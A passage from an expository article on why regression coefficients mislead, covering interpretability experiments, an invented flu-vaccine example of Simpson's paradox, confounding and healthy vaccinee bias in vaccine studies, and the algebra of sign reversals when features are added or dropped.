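| 4 | 800 | a warning about the unusual rooms for half the participants | less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a sentence pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The result also fits Broniatowski's distinction between explaining how a system produced its output and understanding what the output means for a decision. The participants could use the explanation to reproduce the model's arithmetic, but many did not ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom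 apartment.

The researchers designed the traps by looking at the bathroom coefficient and working out where it would fail, and wrote that this would have been much harder with a black box. Seeing the coefficient therefore helped experts looking for a flaw, but hindered laypeople pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only one linear model and one task, so they do not show how doctors would do with the curves of an additive model.

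Fewer features may not help with every task either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, a 2020 study, found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. The estimated effect was 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven professional data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They hid several common faults in the data. Six participants used an additive model and its plots. The other five used SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, on a model made of boosted trees.

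Most of the eleven professionals missed each fault. Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, so that the predictions spiked at that age. Four people found this. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education, which divides the effect between two plots and makes each feature look less important than it is. Only one noticed that three employment categories were the same category under different names. These counts combine both tools, and with eleven people they give only a rough idea of how often professionals miss such faults.

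Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even after a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious features, and some did so even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

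## Why can vaccination seem to raise the risk of flu in one model and lower it in another?

A coefficient can mislead a careful reader even when the data are sound. In Lipton's flu example, the sign of the vaccination coefficient depends on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He gave no figures, so the ones below are invented.

### An invented population

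Of 10,000 people, 2,000 are at high risk of flu because they are very old, very young or have a weak immune system. Doctors urge them to get the vaccine, and 1,600 do. Of the other 8,000, only 2,000 get vaccinated. The vaccine cuts the risk of flu by 40% in both groups, from 20% to 12% for people at high risk and from 5% to 3% for everyone else.

| Group | Vaccinated | Of these, ill with flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, ill with flu |
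|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,600 | 192 (12%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 6,000 | 300 (5%) |
| All | 3,600 | 252 (7.0%) | 6,400 | 380 (5.9%) |

Overall, vaccinated people fell ill more often because 44% of them were at high risk to begin with, compared with 6% of the unvaccinated. Without the vaccine, these 3,600 people would have had 420 cases of flu instead of 252.

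Let V be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else. A linear model with V as its only feature reproduces the bottom row of the table:

estimated risk = 0.059 + 0.011V

Now add a feature H, which is 1 for people at high risk and 0 for the rest:

estimated risk = 0.053 − 0.031V + 0.108H

The people and their illnesses are the same in both models, but adding H changes the coefficient for vaccination from +0.011 to −0.031. With H in the model, the coefficient compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people who have the same risk status. Its value lies between the drop of 0.08 in the high-risk group and the drop of 0.02 among everyone else, because this model uses one vaccination coefficient for both groups. Logistic regression gives the same reversal. The odds ratio, which is the odds of flu for vaccinated people divided by the odds for unvaccinated people, is 1.19 without H and about 0.57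 with it.

As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, both coefficients are correct but suit different purposes. An insurer predicting claims can use the first, while a person deciding whether to get the vaccine needs the second, since the vaccine won't make them older or weaken their immune system. But "the strength of association between vaccination and flu" could describe either number, so a reader has to check the model's other features to know which comparison a coefficient represents.

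Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in a whole population reverses in every subgroup. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* illustrates it with 320 simulated patients who have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Overall, respiratory infections were more common among the vaccinated patients. Yet vaccination halved the risk for patients with mild disease and cut it by 17% for those with severe disease.

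The reversal depends on high-risk people being vaccinated more often than everyone else. If only a quarter of the high-risk group in the invented population had been vaccinated, as in the rest of the population, 4.8% of vaccinated people and 8.0% of unvaccinated people would have caught flu, and the plain comparison would have shown the full 40% reduction. Risk status is a confounder because it influences both vaccination and flu.

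Including the right feature may not be enough if the records are poor. Suppose medical records identify only half of the high-risk people, whether vaccinated or not, and the model uses this incomplete indicator in place of H. The coefficient for vaccination is then −0.005. The sign is right, but the size is only one-sixth of the true effect, and a reader can't tell from the fitted model that 1,000 high-risk people are in the wrong group.

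### Two opposing biases

In real studies, vaccinated people can be either less healthy or healthier than unvaccinated people to begin with. Confounding by indication occurs when the people most likely to get a treatment are those with a medical reason for it. The World Health Organization and many national advisory bodies recommend flu vaccination for people with chronic diseases, who would be ill more often in any case. If researchers do not adjust for this, the vaccine looks less effective than it is, or even harmful, as in the invented population.

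Healthy vaccinee bias makes the vaccine look more effective than it is, because people who are healthier or more careful about their health are more likely to get it. Suppose that only 200 of the 2,000 high-risk people get the vaccine, perhaps because many are too frail to travel to a clinic, and everyone else behaves as before. Then 3.8% of vaccinated people and 8.5% of unvaccinated people fall ill. The vaccine appears to cut the risk by 55%, although it still cuts each person's risk by only 40%.

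Researchers began to suspect this bias because some studies found implausibly large benefits. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) recount in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* that observational studies had found vaccinated elderly people about 50% less likely to die, although estimates put flu's share of deaths in that age group below 10%. A flu vaccine cannot prevent five times as many deaths as flu causes. One proposed explanation is that a small group of frail or terminally ill people seldom get the vaccine and soon die of something else.

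*Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* (Agampodi, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) reserves "healthy vaccinee effect" for differences in health and uses "healthy user bias" for differences in habits, such as wearing a mask. The distinction matters because both biases can involve the same person. Someone with diabetes may get the vaccine because of the diabetes, and may also wash their hands more often than most people. A model that includes diabetes but not hand-washing corrects only for the difference in health.

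### Estimates before and after adjustment

Researchers usually adjust for such differences by adding features like age, sex and chronic diseases to a regression model. Comparing a study's crude and adjusted estimates therefore shows how much adding these features changes the coefficient for vaccination.

Remschmidt and colleagues collected 23 observational studies of flu vaccination that reported both estimates, most of them about elderly people. They compared the health of vaccinated and unvaccinated participants at the start of each study and judged 19 studies to be at high risk of bias. Fourteen had signs of confounding by indication only, two had signs of healthy vaccinee bias only, and three had signs of both.

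They then divided each crude odds ratio by the adjusted one. A result above 1 means that adjustment made the vaccine look more effective.

| Outcome | Crude odds ratio divided by adjusted odds ratio, on average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 1.12 | 1.07 to 1.17 |
| Hospital admission for flu or pneumonia | 1.09 | 1.04 to 1.14 |
| Influenza-like illness | 1.07 | 1.04 to 1.10 |

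These shifts are moderate. Researchers usually report vaccine effectiveness, which is 1 minus the odds ratio. An adjusted odds ratio of 0.70 means an effectiveness of 30%, and a crude ratio 1.12 times as high, or 0.78, means an effectiveness of 22%. Nearly all the studies added age, sex and illnesses in a single step, so we cannot tell from the averages which of these features moved the coefficient.

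In three of the 23 studies, the crude and adjusted estimates lie on opposite sides of 1, the value for no effect. The clearest case is a study by Mangtani and colleagues (2004) of people aged 65 and over, based on British general-practice records from 1989 to 1999. The other two are a Canadian study by Hottes and colleagues (2011) and an American one by Jackson and colleagues (2008). The figures, with 95% intervals where available, come from the review by Remschmidt and colleagues.

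| Study | Outcome | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangtani and colleagues | hospital admission | 1.18 | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.83) |
| Mangtani and colleagues | death from a respiratory cause | 1.32 | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) |
| Hottes and colleagues | hospital admission | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.21) | 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07) |
| Jackson and colleagues | hospital admission | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.10) |

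The British reversal is much like Lipton's example. In the raw data, vaccinated people went to hospital and died of respiratory causes more often. After the researchers adjusted for age, risk group and repeat prescriptions, both ratios fell well below 1. The Canadian and American reversals are weak evidence, because all four of their intervals include 1 and the estimates could have crossed it by chance. The review's averages leave out the British study, which gave no intervals for its crude estimates. In that study, the estimate for hospital admissions shifted by a factor of 1.49, far above the review's average of 1.09.

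More recent figures from Finland show the same pattern. In *Spotlight influenza*, Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021) used national registers covering about a million people aged 65 to 100 in each flu season. In six of seven seasons, vaccinated people had a higher rate of hospital treatment for acute respiratory infections than unvaccinated people. In 2013/14, their rate was 1.4 times as high. After adjustment, the estimated vaccine effectiveness for that season was 6% (95% interval 2% to 10%), and across the seven seasons it ranged from −2% to 6%.

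Adding features can move the estimate in either direction. In one study in the review, Campitelli and colleagues added features in two stages to their model of deaths among elderly people in Ontario. Adding chronic diseases moved the estimate away from 1, as expected when a model corrects for confounding by indication. Adding measures of how well people could manage daily life then moved it back towards 1, as expected when a model corrects for healthy vaccinee bias. The vaccine therefore looked more effective in the model with only chronic diseases added than in the full model.

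### Comparisons in which the vaccine should make no difference

Researchers cannot adjust for a factor nobody recorded, but they can look for signs that it matters. For example, they can compare death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people outside the flu season. If vaccinated people are also less likely to die in July, when almost no flu virus is circulating, the vaccine is unlikely to be the reason.

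Nine of the 23 studies in the review reported at least one statistically significant "effect" of this kind, even after adjustment. Such effects appeared in 67% of the off-season estimates for death from any cause, compared with 26% of those for other outcomes. They were also more common where vaccinated participants had been healthier from the start. Remschmidt and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell whether the adjusted estimates in such studies are too high or too low. They recommended that researchers stop using administrative databases and unspecific outcomes, such as death from any cause, to measure the effects of flu vaccination.

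Some researchers dispute that off-season effects prove bias. Hak and colleagues argued that some flu circulates just before and after the official season, and that an infection can contribute to a death months later. If so, a vaccine could prevent some off-season deaths. Nichol pointed out that vaccination is common among frail people, which conflicts with the idea that they go without it.

An analysis by Wong and colleagues supports the bias explanation. They imitated random assignment with an instrumental variable, something that influences whether people get the vaccine but has no other connection with their health. The off-season effects disappeared, even though this analysis used the same database as their conventional one. If delayed deaths from flu had caused those effects, they should have remained.

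In Finland, the off-season comparison showed confounding in the opposite direction. Baum and colleagues compared hospital treatment for respiratory infections from July to September using hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. Before adjustment, the ratios ranged from 1.08 to 1.40, so vaccinated people did worse even when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. Adjusting for five features (age, sex, vaccination in the previous season, nights in hospital over the past five years and chronic conditions) lowered the ratios to between 1.00 and 1.08, and five of the seven intervals included 1. The researchers also tried 655 other feature sets, and 18 did slightly better.

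Researchers can also keep the outcome and replace the vaccine with something that cannot affect it. Hosseini-Moghaddam, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality*, using records of 2,279,805 people aged 66 or older in Ontario. After adjustment, people who had the flu vaccine in 2019–20 had a 22% lower risk of testing positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. Some researchers had suggested that flu vaccines prime the immune system against other viruses, but Hosseini-Moghaddam and colleagues considered lasting protection of this kind biologically implausible.

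The researchers therefore tested whether a routine health examination in the previous year had a similar "effect". People who had one had a 15% lower risk of infection (95% interval 9% to 22%). An examination does not protect anyone from a virus, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who go for one. Some of it may come from testing, because people who had an examination were less likely to have a COVID-19 test (14.3%, compared with 16.3% of the others).

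The hazard ratio for the examination also changed with the feature set. It was 0.95, with an interval that included 1, when the model included only age and sex, and 0.85 when the model also included illnesses, use of health care, income and other features. If examinations have no effect, the correct value is 1, so the estimate from the larger feature set was less accurate. The examination also did not explain all of the flu vaccine's apparent benefit, which persisted both among people who had been examined and among those who had not.

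A check can also use an outcome that the vaccine should not affect. Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies*, compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19 in Qatar. They matched 812,583 people who had received two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine with the same number who had received none, by sex, age group, nationality, chronic conditions and history of COVID-19 infection. Even so, the hazard ratio for these other deaths was 0.35 in the first six months (95% interval 0.27 to 0.46) and 1.52 afterwards (1.19 to 1.94), so the direction of the apparent effect depended on the period examined.

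Chemaitelly and colleagues think the 1.52 is more likely to come from early deaths among the unvaccinated than from delayed harm from the vaccine. In their explanation, seriously ill people went unvaccinated and died early, which left a healthier unvaccinated group. This has some support from an older study they cite, in which elderly people who could not bathe without help had 13 times the risk of death and were 52% less likely to get a vaccine. People with slower diseases, such as diabetes, may also have been more eager to get vaccinated, which would raise later deaths among the vaccinated. After 990 days, about the same share of each group had died of causes other than COVID-19, 0.070% of the vaccinated and 0.071% of the unvaccinated.

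The vaccine's protection against COVID-19 itself remains after allowing for the bias. There were 29 severe, critical or fatal cases among the vaccinated and 630 among the unvaccinated, for an estimated effectiveness of 95.9%. If the bias affected these cases as strongly as it affected other deaths in the first six months, we can correct for it by dividing the hazard ratio of 0.04 by 0.35. This gives about 0.11, or an effectiveness of almost 90%. The calculation is rough, and Chemaitelly and colleagues leave the true size of the bias open.

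These checks can detect a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people that the model leaves out, if it also affects the control comparison, but they cannot identify the missing feature. A result of no effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two biases may cancel out. In an off-season check, the groups may also be more alike than they were in winter, because many of the frailest people may have died before the season ended, as Baum and colleagues noted. The bias in the check may differ in size from the bias in the main estimate, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably correct the estimate. For example, frailty may matter much more for death from any cause than for catching flu.

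### The vaccine itself

A crude estimate above 1 is therefore not evidence that the flu vaccine makes people ill. A randomised trial prevents this kind of reversal because it assigns the vaccine at random. If a trial vaccinated a random half of each risk group in the invented population, 240 of the 5,000 vaccinated people and 400 of the 5,000 unvaccinated people would fall ill. The coefficient for vaccination would be −0.032, with or without the risk indicator in the model. A real trial leaves small chance differences between the groups, but these tend to shrink as the trial gets larger, even for features nobody recorded.

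According to Hollingsworth, El Guerche‐Séblain and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the benefits of seasonal influenza vaccination*, only randomised trials control for both selection bias and confounding. Companies usually run these trials to get a vaccine licensed, and typically count only laboratory-confirmed flu. But trials are expensive, their participants may not resemble the wider population, and their results apply to the season in which they were run. Remschmidt and colleagues describe flu vaccine trials with clinical outcomes as scarce. Most estimates of how well the vaccine works each year therefore come from observational studies.

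Many of these studies now use a test-negative design. Researchers test patients who have sought care for a respiratory illness, then compare how many of those with and without flu had been vaccinated. Because all the patients went to a doctor, differences in willingness to seek care matter less, although the design is still observational. Hollingsworth and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of observational studies outside hospitals, which estimated effectiveness at 61% against the H1N1 strain that emerged in 2009, 54% against influenza B and 33% against H3N2. Their own summary is that vaccination reduces the risk of flu by about 40% to 60% in seasons when the vaccine matches the circulating strains. They worked for vaccine manufacturers and related organisations, so they had an interest in interpreting the evidence favourably.

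The Finnish estimates for elderly people are lower but also positive. In 2013/14, vaccinated people received hospital treatment for respiratory infections at 1.4 times the rate of unvaccinated people, yet the vaccine's adjusted effectiveness against laboratory-confirmed flu was 45%. Over eight seasons, effectiveness ranged from 16% to 48%, and every 95% interval was above zero.

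## When does adding or dropping a feature reverse a coefficient?

When a developer adds a feature to a linear model, simple algebra gives the exact change in the other coefficients. Suppose a short model estimates an outcome y from a single feature x, and a long model adds a feature z:

short: ŷ = a + αx

long: ŷ = b + βx + γz

An extra regression estimates the added feature from the one already there, ẑ = c + dx. If least squares fits all three to the same cases, then

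α = β + γd

The short model's coefficient for x equals the long model's coefficient plus the coefficient of the omitted feature times that feature's slope on x. To see why, write e for the long model's error in each case, so that y = b + βx + γz + e, and u for the error of the extra regression, so that z = c + dx + u. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = (b + γc) + (β + γd)x + (γu + e)

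Least squares always leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with the features in the model. So u and e are both uncorrelated with x, and so is the last bracket. Only the least-squares line leaves such errors, so the slope β + γd must equal α.

In the invented population from the vaccination example, β is −0.0306 and γ, the coefficient for high risk, is 0.1078. The slope d is the share of vaccinated people who are at high risk (44.44%) minus the share of unvaccinated people who are (6.25%), or 0.3819. The identity gives −0.0306 + 0.1078 × 0.3819 = 0.0106, which is the vaccination coefficient in the model without the risk indicator.

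Economists call this the omitted-variable bias formula, the name used in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026). Statisticians also call it Cochran's formula, and Ding (2024) devotes a chapter to it in *Linear Model and Extensions*. The coefficient of x stays the same if z adds nothing to the long model (γ = 0) or has no linear relation to x (d = 0). Its sign reverses only if γd is larger in magnitude than β and has the opposite sign.

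The identity holds exactly for least squares but not for logistic regression. Suppose a treatment goes to half of each of two equally large groups, chosen at random. It raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 50% in the other, which multiplies the odds by 4 in both. In the two groups combined, recovery rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. The logistic coefficient for treatment is therefore 1.39 with group in the model and 1.24 without it, even though group and treatment are unrelated. This kind of shift makes the coefficient smaller but does not change its sign.

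### The condition for two features

The comparison is easier if every variable has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, since slopes between two variables then equal correlations. Let r₁ be the correlation of x with y, r₂ the correlation of z with y, and ρ the correlation between the two features. The short model's coefficient for x is r₁, and the long model's is

β = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

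The denominator is always positive, so the coefficient has the same sign as the numerator. Adding z reverses the coefficient of x exactly when ρr₂ has the same sign as r₁ and is larger in absolute value.

*Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (Spanos, 2016) gives an example in which y has a correlation of r₁ = 0.5 with x and r₂ = 0.7 with z, and the correlation between x and z is ρ = 0.8. Because ρr₂ = 0.56 is slightly larger than r₁, adding z to the model changes the coefficient of x from +0.5 to (0.5 − 0.56) / 0.36 = −0.167. The coefficient of z is 0.833. For instance, x could be the number of rooms in a flat, z its floor area and y its price. Flats with more rooms would cost more overall, but among flats of the same area, those with more rooms would cost slightly less.

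If z is reversed, so that its correlations are −0.7 and −0.8, the coefficient of x is still −0.167 and only the coefficient of z changes sign. Spanos adds that the three correlations must be possible together, which requires 1 − r₁² − r₂² − ρ² + 2r₁r₂ρ to be positive, as it is here (0.18).

Spanos argues that α and β are different quantities, so an estimate of one is not a failed estimate of the other. He disagrees with the many textbooks that would call the short model misspecified because it lacks a relevant feature. Both models in his example satisfy the statistical assumptions of linear regression, and he sees nothing paradoxical in the coefficients' different signs.

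He is more worried about models whose assumptions are false, because then neither coefficient is reliable. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule found a correlation of 0.95 between England's death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both had fallen, and Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing this to the progress of science, but he dismissed the correlation as nonsense. The usual calculation assumes independent observations, and the yearly figures were not independent, so searching for a feature to explain the correlation was the wrong response.

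### Collinearity is not required

People often blame a surprising sign on collinearity, where a feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. A factor of 1 means no overlap, while a factor of 4 means the overlap has doubled the coefficient's standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples. Common rules of thumb treat factors below 5 or 10 as harmless.

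But the variance inflation factor depends only on the features, while a reversal also depends on the outcome. If r₁ is small, a weak correlation between the features is enough to cause one. In the vaccination example, flu has a correlation of 0.02 with vaccination and 0.15 with high risk, and the two features have a correlation of 0.46 with each other. The product of the last two numbers is 0.07, more than three times 0.02, so the sign reverses even though the variance inflation factor is only 1.27.

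A reversal occurred with even less overlap in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) investigated whether language models store common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. They trained a classifier to recognise a model's internal representation of "up", then used regression to relate the classifier's score to two features of each phrase, frequency (how often the phrase occurs) and predictability (how likely "up" is to follow the verb). A lower score means that the "up" in the phrase looks less like the ordinary word.

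They also tested Whisper, a speech-recognition model, using a classifier that had also learned to recognise "up" inside longer words. In the decoder, which produces the text, the coefficient of frequency was −0.09 when the regression left out predictability and +0.05 when it included predictability. The correlation between frequency and predictability was 0.31, and the variance inflation factor was 1.10. The score had a correlation of −0.022 with frequency and −0.129 with predictability. The condition for a reversal holds because 0.31 × 0.129 is about 0.04, which is larger than 0.022.

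This is weak evidence about Whisper, because the 95% intervals for both coefficients include zero (−0.18 to 0.01 and −0.11 to 0.22). Houghton and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient as the real effect and the positive one as an artefact of the correlation between the features. They consider the opposite explanation, that frequency only seemed to lower the score because frequent phrases are also predictable. They reject it because the two regressions disagree, but the regressions would disagree under either explanation.

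Houghton and colleagues flagged three of their ten tests as at risk of a reversal, but found only this one. In the other two tests, frequency and predictability correlate with the score in opposite directions. A positive correlation between the features then pushes both coefficients away from zero, so neither can reverse. Their simplified threshold does not account for the direction of these correlations. Only the test in which the sign changed meets the full condition.

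Under strong collinearity, a coefficient's sign can also change from sample to sample, even when the feature set stays the same. Suppose r₁ = 0.60, r₂ = 0.62 and ρ = 0.95, which gives a variance inflation factor of about 10. The coefficient of x is (0.60 − 0.589) / 0.0975 = 0.11. If r₁ were 0.58 in another sample, the coefficient would be −0.09. A difference that small could easily arise by chance between two samples of 300 people. More data would settle this sign, but in the vaccination example the two models would keep their opposite signs however many people the data covered.

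### Which features can a developer drop?

A coefficient's t-value, which most statistical programs print, is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Dropping a feature cannot reverse the sign of a retained coefficient whose t-value is larger in absolute size than that of the dropped feature. The economist Edward Leamer published this theorem in *A result on the sign of restricted least-squares estimates* (1975) and restated it in his slides *S-values* (2015).

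Dropping a feature cannot reverse the sign of another feature's coefficient if that coefficient has the larger t-value in absolute value. To see why, suppose a model has two features, x and z, with standard deviations of 1, coefficients β and γ, and correlation ρ. Each feature predicts the other equally well, so their coefficients have the same standard error, and the feature with the larger t-value also has the larger coefficient. Dropping z changes the coefficient of x from β to β + γρ. If β is larger than γ in absolute value, it is also larger than γρ, because ρ is less than 1 in absolute value. The sum therefore keeps the sign of β. With more features in the model, the same argument applies to the parts of x and z that the remaining features cannot predict.

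A larger t-value for the dropped feature permits a reversal but does not guarantee one. After multiplication by ρ, that t-value must still be larger in magnitude than the remaining feature's, and γρ must have the opposite sign from β. In the vaccination example, the t-values are about −5.4 for vaccination and 16 for high risk. Multiplying 16 by the correlation of 0.46 gives 7.3, which is more than 5.4, so dropping the risk indicator reverses the sign. This happens even though the vaccination coefficient was far beyond the usual threshold for significance, because significance only measures the uncertainty from a limited sample.

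The theorem covers dropping one feature at a time. Suppose that

y = x₁ − 0.9x₂ − 0.9x₃ + noise

where all features have a standard deviation of 1, x₁ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In a large sample, the t-value of x₁ is nearly three times the size of the others, because x₂ and x₃ can almost replace each other. Dropping only x₂ leaves x₁ with a coefficient of 0.96. Dropping both gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.08.

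This example contradicts a conjecture in Leamer's slides. He suggested that fitting the full model, and then refitting it with each feature left out in turn, would reveal every sign a coefficient takes across all possible feature sets. Here, those models all give x₁ a positive coefficient, but a model that omits more than one feature gives it a different sign.

### Adding several features

Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, extended the condition to any number of added features. Let x̂ and ŷ be the best linear estimates of x and y from the added features alone. Let Rₓ be the correlation between x and x̂, and R_y the correlation between y and ŷ. Adding all the features reverses the coefficient of x exactly when

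Rₓ × R_y × r(x̂, ŷ) / r(x, y) > 1

where r stands for the correlation between the two variables in brackets. If the model already contains other features, the formula applies to what they leave unexplained of x, y and the added features.

The added features must therefore predict both x and y well, and the two estimates must rise and fall together. With a single added feature, r(x̂, ŷ) is either 1 or −1, and the formula becomes the two-feature condition above. Knaeble and Dutter state at one point that size alone determines whether the coefficient reverses in this case, but their formula also requires the signs to match.

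Since r(x̂, ŷ) cannot exceed 1, no reversal is possible if Rₓ × R_y is smaller than the size of r(x, y). This also rules out a reversal by any subset of the added features, because a subset cannot predict better than the full set. For example, suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.3, and ten features together explain 25% of the variance of x and 30% of the variance of y. Then Rₓ is 0.5, R_y is about 0.55, and their product is about 0.27, so the sign stays the same in all 1,024 models that a developer could build by adding any subset of the ten features.

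Knaeble and Dutter hope that experts can use this test for features nobody recorded, by judging how well those features could predict x and y. They argue that a causal reading of a coefficient becomes more acceptable if its sign stays the same whichever features are included from a set known to contain all the confounders. They mention a study of children in which Davis and colleagues fitted three models with different feature sets to relate rice consumption to arsenic in urine. All three coefficients for rice were statistically significant, but the models could all have lacked the same confounder, and Davis and colleagues called rice only a potential source of exposure.

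### Features nobody recorded

Economists often use a method by Emily Oster to judge whether unrecorded features could explain away a coefficient. The method compares two slopes. The first comes from regressing x on the unrecorded features' combined contribution to the outcome, and the second comes from regressing x on the recorded features' combined contribution. The first slope divided by the second is called δ. Researchers usually report the δ at which the coefficient of x would be exactly zero in the full model, which includes the unrecorded features. They call the result robust if the absolute value of this δ is above 1.

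Masten and Poirier (2026), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, showed that reversing a coefficient's sign may take a much smaller δ than reducing the coefficient to zero. They proved that the smallest δ compatible with a reversed sign is never more than 1 in absolute value, no matter how large a δ is needed to reach zero, so no sign would ever count as robust by the usual standard.

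Their main example comes from Satyanath and colleagues, who studied 229 German towns and cities and found that the Nazi Party gained more members where there were more clubs and associations. The coefficient was 0.17. A negative coefficient also fits the data at a δ of only 0.586, although reducing the coefficient to exactly zero takes a δ of −32, which on its own makes the result seem extremely robust.

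The coefficient can change sign without passing through zero because a single δ may be compatible with up to three different coefficients. At a δ of 0.99, the data on German towns fit coefficients of −18.66, −0.09 and 1.74 equally well. The extreme values appear because the method allows unrecorded features that, together with the recorded ones, predict x almost perfectly. Such near-total collinearity can make coefficients very large, and Masten and Poirier show that δ then approaches 1.

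They suggest limiting how large the omitted-variable bias may be. If the bias is at most twice the original coefficient, and all the features together could explain the outcome completely, the sign in the German example still reverses at a δ of 0.676. The required δ rises to 2.83 under Oster's milder rule of thumb, which assumes that the unrecorded features can raise the explained share by only 30%. How easily the sign reverses therefore depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

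Masten and Poirier also reanalysed 34 regressions from 12 papers in leading economics journals. Under Oster's rule of thumb, the median δ needed to bring the coefficient to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to reverse its sign was only 1.0. Capping the bias at ten times the original coefficient raised the median for a sign reversal to just 1.21.

By the omitted-variable identity, the long coefficient is α − γd. If γd grows steadily from zero, the coefficient has to pass through zero before its sign can change, so unrecorded features don't generally reverse coefficients more easily than they cancel them. The jump comes from using δ to measure the strength of the unrecorded features. Masten and Poirier discuss two other measures, one by Cinelli and Hazlett and one by Diegert and colleagues, under which reaching zero and reversing the sign take the same strength.

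δ is also a poor measure of strength in the ordinary sense. Suppose there is one recorded and one unrecorded feature, uncorrelated and on the same scale. If the unrecorded feature is ten times as strongly related to both x and y, δ is 1. If it is only a tenth as strongly related to both, δ is still 1.

### Confounders, mediators and common effects

The formulas show when two models conflict, but not which one to believe. If the goal is to learn what changing x would do to y, the choice depends on how the added feature z came to be related to x and y. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences". In all three cases x may also influence y directly, and there are no other confounders.

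| Diagram | Type of added feature | Coefficient that gives the total effect of x on y |
|---|---|---|
| x ← z → y | confounder | the one from the long model |
| x → z → y | mediator | the one from the short model |
| x → z ← y | common effect | the one from the short model |

Risk status is the confounder in the vaccination example, so the short model mixes the effect of the vaccine with the effect of being old or frail. In *Odds are the sign is right*, Knaeble and Chan (2018) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in recommending separate figures for each group when the grouping variable is a confounder.

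A mediator is a step on the way from x to y. Suppose vaccination raises the share of people with protective antibodies from 20% to 80%, and antibodies lower the risk of flu by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that vaccinated people mix more freely with others, which raises their risk by 1 point. The total effect of vaccination is 1 − 5 × 0.6 = −2 points. If a developer adds an antibody test to the model, the coefficient for vaccination becomes +1 point, because it now compares people with the same antibody status. That figure is correct for the part of the effect that comes from behaviour, but a patient who read it as the effect of getting the vaccine would wrongly decide against it.

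Adding a common effect of x and y to a model can mislead even more, because it creates an association that does not correspond to any influence of x on y. Suppose that severe asthma makes flu slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.2, and that both illnesses keep people off work, each with a correlation of 0.65 with the number of days off. Adding days off to a model that estimates the severity of flu changes the coefficient for asthma from 0.2 to (0.2 − 0.65²) / (1 − 0.65²), or about −0.39. Among people with equally long absences, those with severe asthma tend to have milder flu because the asthma accounts for much of their time off, not because it protects them.

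We cannot tell from the data alone which diagram is correct. With suitable strengths for the arrows, any of the three could produce Spanos's correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and therefore the same reversal. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as which event happened first. Knaeble and Dutter cite several studies in which controlling for the wrong kind of feature increases bias. The apparent benefit of health examinations in Ontario also moved further from the truth as the researchers added features.

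A developer who wants only accurate predictions has no reason to avoid mediators. An antibody test may predict flu better than anything else in the records. But a program that selects features by accuracy doesn't use the diagram, so it can produce an accurate model whose coefficients don't measure what users want to know.

### How often signs change

Pavlides and Perlman calculated how often Simpson's paradox would occur if every way of dividing a population by three yes-or-no variables were equally likely. Knaeble and Chan report the result as about one table in sixty. A linear coefficient reverses more often, because it can change sign when the association reverses in only one of the two subgroups. In Knaeble and Chan's simulations, about a fifth of the tables that meet the correlation condition for a reversal also show Simpson's paradox. These figures imply that adding the third variable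 reverses the coefficient in about one table in twelve. Real variables are not random, so this is only a rough benchmark.

Studies of the "vibration of effects" measure the problem in real data by modeling the same outcome with many different feature sets. In *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification* (2015), Patel, Burford and Ioannidis used a large US health survey to relate 417 variables to the risk of death. They adjusted every model for age and sex. For each variable, they fitted one model for each possible combination of 13 other features, such as smoking and income, giving 8,192 models per variable and about 3.4 million in total.

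For 31% of the 417 variables, the estimates at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the models pointed in opposite directions. One was α-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, which was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others. A variable can meet this criterion even if only about one model in a hundred gives an estimate with the opposite sign from the rest, and neither estimate has to be statistically significant. Few epidemiologists would choose many of the 8,192 models, since half of them leave out smoking.

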